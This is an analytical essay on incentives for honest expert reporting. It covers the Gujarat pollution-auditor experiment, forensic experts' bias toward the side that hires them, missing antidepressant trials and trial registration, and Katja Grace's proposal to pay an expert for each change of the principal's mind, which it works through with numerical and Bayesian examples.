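In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing who pays such inspectors and adding spot checks makes them more honest. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but rarely looked closely at the reports.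 Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. Taking and testing the samples properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system with four parts:

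- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched those of the engineers. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

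The engineers measured the pollution itself, so their visits checked whether auditors had given the true answer. Under the accuracy payments, each check also affected an auditor's pay for more than one plant, because the auditor's overall score set the fee for every audit. An auditor with ten plants could lose 175,000 rupees by falling from the top group to the bottom one.

To see what happened under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the other plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' figures, 73 per cent, fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors'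 readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers'. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

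### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of all four parts, because each treated plant received them together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. Auditors could pocket the extra pay if nobody checked their work, and even with checks they would have a reason to be lenient if they still depended on the plant for future work.

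Auditors under the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before the accuracy payments began, so the other three parts of the system together had an effect. The auditors' reported readings then drifted down as plants cleaned up, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began. No similar jump occurred at the other plants. This suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, since something else might have changed at the treated plants at the start of the second year.

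The experiment also gave tentative evidence about the checks. Near its end, auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system if engineers had recently checked their work at one. They had probably not expected checks there.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better firms joining the new system, or to firms becoming more honest because they had more money.

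### Experts who read the same files

The Gujarat auditors had a financial reason to please the plants. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether experts favour the side that hires them even when their fee doesn't depend on the answer. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others to believe that the defence had.

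Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which researchers offered experts free training in two common methods of scoring an offender's risk, in return for later paid work at $100 a file. When the experts came back, a retired lawyer posing as either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer presented the case for 15 minutes. The experts then scored real sex offenders from old cases, believing that the state might detain these people for a long time. Only four experts guessed that it was an experiment.

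Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference this large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert will score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

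On one method, a checklist for psychopathy, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as a court might. According to Pacific Standard, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. Ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. The bias was weaker on the other method, which leaves less to the expert's judgement.

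Earlier studies of real trials had found similar gaps, but lawyers might have caused them by choosing experts who already agreed with them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, note that random assignment rules out this explanation. They also found that experts knew about the problem in general but often did not think it applied to them. A preference for honesty offers less protection if experts can favour their client without noticing. The experiment doesn't show why experts favoured their client, but they may have felt part of a team or hoped for more work.

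These experts saw all the evidence and were biased in how they scored it. A later experiment found bias in which evidence participants emphasised. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to judge whether a child's allegation of sexual abuse was credible. Each participant was told to imagine working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court.

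The participants' credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. But those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's side did. A structured method for comparing rival explanations made no significant difference.

A payer who cannot sway an expert can still choose one whose views already suit them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Nine per cent would work on death penalty cases for the defence but not the prosecution, and these tended to oppose the death penalty most strongly. None would do the reverse.

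A lawyer can also consult several experts and call only one to testify, selecting among opinions rather than items of evidence. If each expert independently has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the conclusion the lawyer wants, a lawyer who consults five has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one who does. A court that knows only about the expert who testifies cannot correct for this.

### Missing antidepressant trials

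Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues measured how much the published record leaves out. Doctors usually learn about trials from journals, but a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report all its relevant trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The researchers could therefore compare the journal articles with a nearly complete set of results.

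The FDA had records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. It judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared in a journal, and another 11 appeared in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, made the result look positive. Only three were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94 per cent, while the FDA had judged 51 per cent of all the trials positive. The published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did.

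Even a sceptical reading would not have fully corrected this. A doctor who knew there had been 74 trials and counted the 23 missing ones as negative would have concluded that 65 per cent were positive. That is much closer to the truth but still too high, because the doctor would have counted the 11 misleading articles as positive.

The study cannot show whether companies didn't submit negative results or journals rejected them. Readers don't see the results in either case, but penalizing companies would not stop journals from preferring positive results.

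In a 2022 paper with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Each effect size in the table is the drug's advantage over a placebo, measured in standard deviations.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's records | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
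| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Reporting improved, but eight of the 15 negative trials of the newer drugs were still not reported accurately. Six went unpublished. The other two appeared in one article that pooled their results and used a different method to handle patients who dropped out, which made the combined result positive. The researchers found no bias for the two newest drugs.

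### Registration as a check on completeness

One possible reason for the improvement is *trial registration*. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before it starts and state the main result they plan to measure. Readers can then check journals against the register to see if a registered trial is missing or if an article emphasises a different measure from the registered one.

The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73 per cent over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post their basic results.

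The newer trials in the 2022 study fit the idea that registration helps. Eight of the 30 trials have no registration number, and six of those went unpublished. All 22 trials with a number appeared in a journal, although two of them were in the misleading pooled article. This comparison does not prove that registration was the cause. Turner and colleagues note that lawsuits and bad publicity were also pressuring companies during these years, and might have improved reporting without any new rules.

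Registration also depends on enforcement. By the time of the 2022 study, fines under the 2007 law could have exceeded $5 billion, but the government had not collected them. In terms of the spot-check condition, F was large but the chance of paying it was close to zero. Many journals also still published trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

Even a complete register does not make journals publish negative results. Turner and colleagues recommend *Registered Reports*, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and provisionally decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

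Registration works for trials because they are planned and have a starting date. Much of the evidence on a question like open borders is historical records and existing data, which an expert can examine before registering anything. By the time Grace's principal asks the question, the acquaintance has already seen the evidence, so it is too late to register it.

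## Paying the expert for each change of mind

In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace proposes that the principal set a period, such as a month, and pay the expert a fixed fee each time the principal's answer changes within it. The direction of the change doesn't matter, so an expert who talks the principal out of "no" earns one fee and can earn another by talking the principal back into it. This remedy does not need a register, an opponent or an outcome.

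Grace argues that an expert who wants to earn as much as possible must leave the principal with the right conclusion. Suppose the expert stops while the principal's answer differs from the full-evidence verdict. If the expert then showed all the remaining items, the principal would reach that verdict. That would take at least one more change of mind, so the expert could have earned at least one more fee.

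Suppose a principal measures evidence in bits, with positive numbers for "yes" and negative numbers for "no". She starts at −0.5, a slight lean towards "no". The expert has five items, worth +1, −1, +3, −2 and −2, and shows them in that order.

| Item shown | Running total | Principal's answer | Fees earned so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | No | 0 |
| +1 | +0.5 | Yes | 1 |
| −1 | −0.5 | No | 2 |
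| +3 | +2.5 | Yes | 3 |
| −2 | +0.5 | Yes | 3 |
| −2 | −1.5 | No | 4 |

The expert earns four fees, and the principal ends at "no", the verdict that the full evidence supports. If the expert stopped after the third change, the principal would end at "yes" and the expert would earn one fee less. The expert can't earn more than four fees by showing the items in another order, because each change to "yes" needs an item that favours "yes", and there are only two.

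The expert can earn the same four fees while hiding the −1, because showing only +1, −2, +3 and −2 still changes the principal's mind four times. Grace allows for this, since the contract promises the correct conclusion but "maybe not all of the evidence". The principal then finishes at −0.5 and thinks "yes" has a 41 per cent chance. With the full evidence, the principal would finish at −1.5 and put the chance at 26 per cent, so "no" could still be wrong.

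### What the fee has to outweigh

An expert with a stake in "yes" may prefer to stop after the third change. If the stake is $20 and the fee is $10, stopping there earns $50 (three fees plus the stake), while going on earns $40 (four fees). If the fee is $30, stopping earns $110 and going on earns $120. Whatever the items are, a fee larger than the stake is enough to keep the expert from stopping early, because one more change earns the expert more than the stake. The principal therefore only needs to know an upper limit on the stake.

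Showing the remaining items may also take work. Grace adds that the principal need not always respond to evidence, as long as there is some probability of a change once the expert has shown everything. Call that probability q, the stake g and the cost of showing the remaining items c. An expert who shows them gains the fee and loses the stake only if the principal's mind changes, so going on pays if

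q × (fee − g) > c, or fee > g + c/q

With a stake of $20 and a cost of $5, the fee must exceed $25 if the principal is certain to respond, and $40 if the chance of a response is one in four.

Grace is right that even a small chance that the principal will respond to the evidence is enough to make the expert show it. But a principal who responds only one time in four will usually see all the evidence and still keep the wrong answer.

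### How much the principal has to read

The proof also assumes that the principal has time to examine all the evidence the expert still holds. Take the earlier example with eight items, five for the true answer and three for the false one. Suppose the principal starts at −0.5 and counts each item as one bit. If the principal can examine only three items, the expert earns the most by showing a "yes" item, then a "no" item, then another "yes" item. The principal ends at "yes" whichever answer is true. If the principal can examine four, the expert adds a "no" item, and the principal ends at "no", again whichever answer is true.

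This agrees with the earlier proof that no contract can reward the truth if the expert can make the same reports in both worlds. Grace's contract starts to work at seven items, when an expert who alternates runs out of items for the false answer. A bonus for four items on one side worked sooner, but unlike Grace's contract, it required the principal to know that the false side never has more than three.

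A large pool makes the contract expensive. If 500 items support the true answer and 300 support the false one, an expert who alternates between them can change the principal's mind about 600 times. At $30 a change, the bill is about $18,000, and the principal has to read at least 600 items. Grace wanted a way for the principal to hire an expert without examining the evidence, but this contract rewards the expert for making the principal read a lot of it. With two opposed experts, the principal might need to read only one item.

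The principal can't simply cap the bill. In the five-item example, a cap of three fees gives the expert no financial reason to go past the third change, which leaves the principal at "yes". Halving the fee after each change would keep the total below twice the first fee, but if the first fee is $100, the fourth is $12.50, which no longer outweighs a $20 stake.

### Getting the principal to admit a change

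A principal could read all the evidence, privately change their mind and never say so. Grace proposes that the principal commit to acting on the declared answer if the period ends with no further evidence. Suppose that choosing the wrong action costs $1,000. After the first item in the example, the principal thinks "yes" has a 59 per cent chance, and so expects to lose about $170 more by acting on "no" than by acting on "yes". That is more than the $30 fee they would save by hiding the change. Hiding it saves money only when the chance of "yes" is between 50 and 51.5 per cent.

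If no action depends on the answer, Grace suggests that the principal commit to betting on it. Some outcome must eventually settle the bet, though it can come long after the principal has paid the expert. The principal shouldn't bet against the expert, because an expert who stands to win $100 if the principal backs the wrong answer has more at stake in the bet than in the $30 fee.

These commitments take effect only at the end of the period, so the principal might still refuse to declare earlier changes of mind and wait for more evidence to arrive free. The expert can therefore show one item at a time and continue only after each payment. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) studies a similar problem, in which an agent can prove their competence to a firm, but the firm may then have no reason to pay. The agent does best by giving away part of the information at first and selling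 the rest "in dribs and drabs". This recovers only part of what the information is worth, but bringing in a third party lets the agent recover as much as possible.

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Grace's proposal, but the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, later tried something close to it. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments about the future of AI. Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022) noted that several of the prizes required entrants to move the judges' probabilities. The judges put the chance of a catastrophe from AI under certain conditions at 15 per cent, and an entrant could win $500,000 by moving that figure down to 7 per cent or up to 35.

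Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, recognised that entrants might not trust the judges to admit that an entry had changed their minds. The fund had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that its views were right. It therefore asked an outside panel of forecasters to review some of the entries, and promised further prizes if the panel thought the judges had wrongly denied an entry a prize. The contest never tested whether this safeguard was enough, because FTX filed for bankruptcy and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay.

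### When the evidence agrees with the principal

An expert whose items all support the principal's starting answer earns nothing under Grace's contract, however good the evidence is. This can discourage the expert from studying the question at all. Suppose the principal and the expert both think "yes" has a 10 per cent chance, and a study costing the expert $30 would settle the matter. A $100 fee for a change of mind is then worth only $10 on average, so the expert won't do the study. Meanwhile, an expert with many weak items that contradict one another could earn many fees.

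A base fee would persuade the expert to take the job, but the expert could collect it without doing the work. Paying a small amount for each relevant item would reward the search, and the proof would still hold because showing more would never reduce the expert's pay. The Future Fund dealt with the problem by offering a separate $200,000 prize for a new standard reference on one of its questions. People who agreed with the fund could win it.

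The fund's large prizes also differed from Grace's fees because they rewarded a shift past a fixed threshold. A commenter on Beckstead's announcement, who also pointed readers to Grace's post, objected that a threshold would lead someone with evidence on both sides to show only one side. The commenter proposed paying a fixed amount per bit of movement instead.

In the five-item example, the items move the odds by nine bits in total, counting both directions, and the expert is paid for all nine if they show every item, in any order. Hiding the −1 now costs the expert money, so the principal reaches the right odds as well as the right answer. The expert also earns something for evidence that confirms the starting answer. But the principal must report their odds honestly, and a commitment to act can't enforce that, because the principal would act the same way at −0.5 as at −1.5.

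### How often a careful reader changes their mind

So far the principal has taken the items at face value. A principal who follows Bayes' rule and allows for how the expert chooses items will change their mind less often. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show how much movement in beliefs to expect. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes", so uncertainty is 0.25 at even odds and 0 at certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so it cannot exceed 0.25.

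The proof takes one line of algebra. If p changes to r, then

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. A Bayesian's next belief must equal the current one on average, because anyone who expects to become more confident should already be more confident. So p − r averages zero, and so does the right side.

Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wonders whether both will be heads. The probability starts at 1/4. If the tosses are a head and then a tail, it rises to 1/2 and falls to 0, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is a tail, it falls straight to 0, a movement of 1/16. The average movement over the four possible results is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty at the start.

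Suppose the principal starts at 40 per cent, switches to "yes" when the belief reaches 60 per cent and switches back when it falls to 40. Expected movement still equals the expected fall in uncertainty if the principal records p only at the start and at each change of answer. Each change then adds at least 0.2², or 0.04, to the movement, however gradually the belief got there. Uncertainty starts at 0.24, so the principal pays for at most 0.24/0.04 = 6 changes on average.

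The real maximum is even lower. When a Bayesian's belief in "yes" reaches 60 per cent, "yes" is true at least 60 per cent of the time. Since "yes" is true only 40 per cent of the time overall, the principal can reach that point in at most two thirds of cases. Each later change can likewise follow the one before it in at most two thirds of cases, so the average number of changes is at most 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + ..., which adds up to 2.

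| Probabilities at which the answer changes | Limit from squared movement | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | 625 | 24.5 |
| 40% and 60% | 6 | 2 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With a $30 fee and a gap from 40 to 60 per cent, a Bayesian principal would therefore pay at most $60 on average. Without a gap, the number of changes has no limit, because a belief can cross 50 per cent repeatedly in tiny steps. With the gap, however, the contract can end on either answer if the full evidence puts the probability of "yes" between 40 and 60 per cent.

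An expert who earns the same fee for every change of mind prefers small changes. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) study a related problem, how to reveal information so that a Bayesian audience feels as much suspense or surprise as possible. In their analysis of mystery novels, plot twists become less likely but more dramatic as the book goes on (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?*, 2015).

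The principal could discourage small changes by paying in proportion to the square of each one. Another commenter on the Future Fund's contest argued that a change a tenth as large is worth about a hundredth as much to someone making a decision, which would justify such a payment. If the payment were $1,000 times the square of each change, a Bayesian principal would pay at most $250 on average, and the expert couldn't raise that average by splitting the same information into more steps.

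Buyers who agree to each price separately have some protection too. *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, 2025) shows that a seller gains nothing from releasing information in instalments if the buyer starts with the same beliefs, but can earn more that way if their beliefs differ. Suppose a manager must choose between two options, and the right choice is worth $1,000. The manager is 90 per cent sure which option is right, while the seller thinks both are equally likely to be. The manager would pay $100 for the answer. The seller instead offers a free test that will either prove the manager right or reduce the manager's confidence to 50 per cent, at which point the answer is worth $500. The manager sees a one-in-five chance of needing to buy the answer, but the seller puts the chance at five in nine and so expects to earn about $278. Even then, the seller's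 expected revenue has an upper limit, however many instalments there are. Grace's principal gives up this protection by agreeing at the start to pay for every later change.

### A principal who expects selection

Even if the principal no longer takes items at face value, the first step of Grace's proof still holds, provided that showing everything always leads to the full-evidence verdict. However the principal reads an incomplete set, an expert who stops at the wrong answer could still earn a fee by showing the rest.

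In the eight-item example, suppose the principal starts at 45 per cent for "yes" and knows about the five-to-three split. In one equilibrium, the expert shows three "yes" items whichever answer is true, so those items don't change the principal's belief. If the expert then shows a fourth, it proves "yes" and the expert earns one fee. If not, the principal concludes "no" and pays nothing. The principal always reaches the right answer and changes their mind at most once, compared with six or seven times when they take the items at face value.

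The proof is more likely to fail when the principal doesn't know how much evidence the expert has. Suppose the expert shows all the evidence and, taken together, it favours "yes", but the principal suspects that the expert is hiding "no" items and stays at "no". The expert earns nothing, and the principal keeps the wrong answer.

The principal can avoid this by separating the declared answer from their private belief. The contract could define the declared answer as whichever side is ahead in the running total, and require a fee each time the lead changes. A sceptical principal can then declare "yes" without yet believing it. If the expert has enough "no" items to reverse the lead, the expert earns another fee by showing them. Once the period ends, the principal can believe the declared answer, because an expert who could have reversed it would have done so.

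This version of the contract doesn't require the principal to be naive, but both sides must agree on the weight of each item, and the principal has a reason to understate any weight that would trigger a fee. Because the running total is not what the principal believes, the Bayesian limit on the number of changes no longer applies, and the expert could again collect the 600 fees.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to limit selection. Its market pays many traders for evidence as well as forecasts, and can use the submitted evidence to settle a question that has no outcome. The market limits how far any one trader can shift the expected result by withholding evidence, so withholding gains the trader very little.

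### Readers who overreact

Real people's beliefs often move more than a Bayesian's would. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found 20 per cent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025), a survey of Americans' wage expectations, reports a far larger excess. The average movement was 518 per cent of the average fall in uncertainty, and the paper's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess. An expert working for a principal whose beliefs move too much would earn more in fees than the evidence justifies.

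Augenblick and Rabin calculate that if a Bayesian starts at even odds, there is less than a 5 per cent chance that their belief will swing between 25 and 75 per cent eleven times. A principal who has paid for that many large swings should suspect that they are misreading the evidence.

Overreaction can also make the final answer wrong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in betting and financial markets, that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. Suppose one item is worth +4 bits and five others are worth −0.5 each, so that the full evidence favours "yes" by 1.5. A principal who reads the strong item as +3 and each weak one as −0.75 will favour "no" by 0.75 after seeing all six, even though the expert has done all that the contract can require. Grace's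 proof guarantees only the verdict that this principal would reach after seeing everything, which is the verdict the full evidence supports only if the principal weighs the items correctly.

### Questions about what someone ought to do

Grace thinks the method also works for "ought" questions, even if the expert doesn't understand or share the principal's values. Scoring rules and bets need an outcome, so they can't handle such questions, but a commitment to act can. For example, someone unsure whether they ought to support open borders can promise to donate to whichever campaign matches their declared answer.

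The expert only needs to know what might change the principal's mind. An expert who doesn't care about national traditions can still show a study of how immigration affects them and see whether the principal responds. Not knowing the principal's values may even lead the expert to show more evidence. Near the end of the period, showing an unused item might earn a fee and can't reduce the fees already earned, so an expert who can't tell which items matter has a reason to show them all.

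This is an advantage over paying for correct answers, but it depends on what the question means. The contract has the right goal if the right answer is whatever the principal's own values imply once they know the facts. But if there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on the principal's values, a principal with bad values could learn all the facts and still get the answer wrong.

Moral arguments also differ from the items in the proof. The principal can confirm that a study is genuine but has no similar way to check an argument, and an argument's force may depend on what the principal heard before it. The expert can also invent new arguments, whereas the stock of genuine studies is fixed for the period. If the expert can always think of one more argument that would change the principal's mind, the principal can never reach a full set of evidence, and the answer depends on when the period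 ends.
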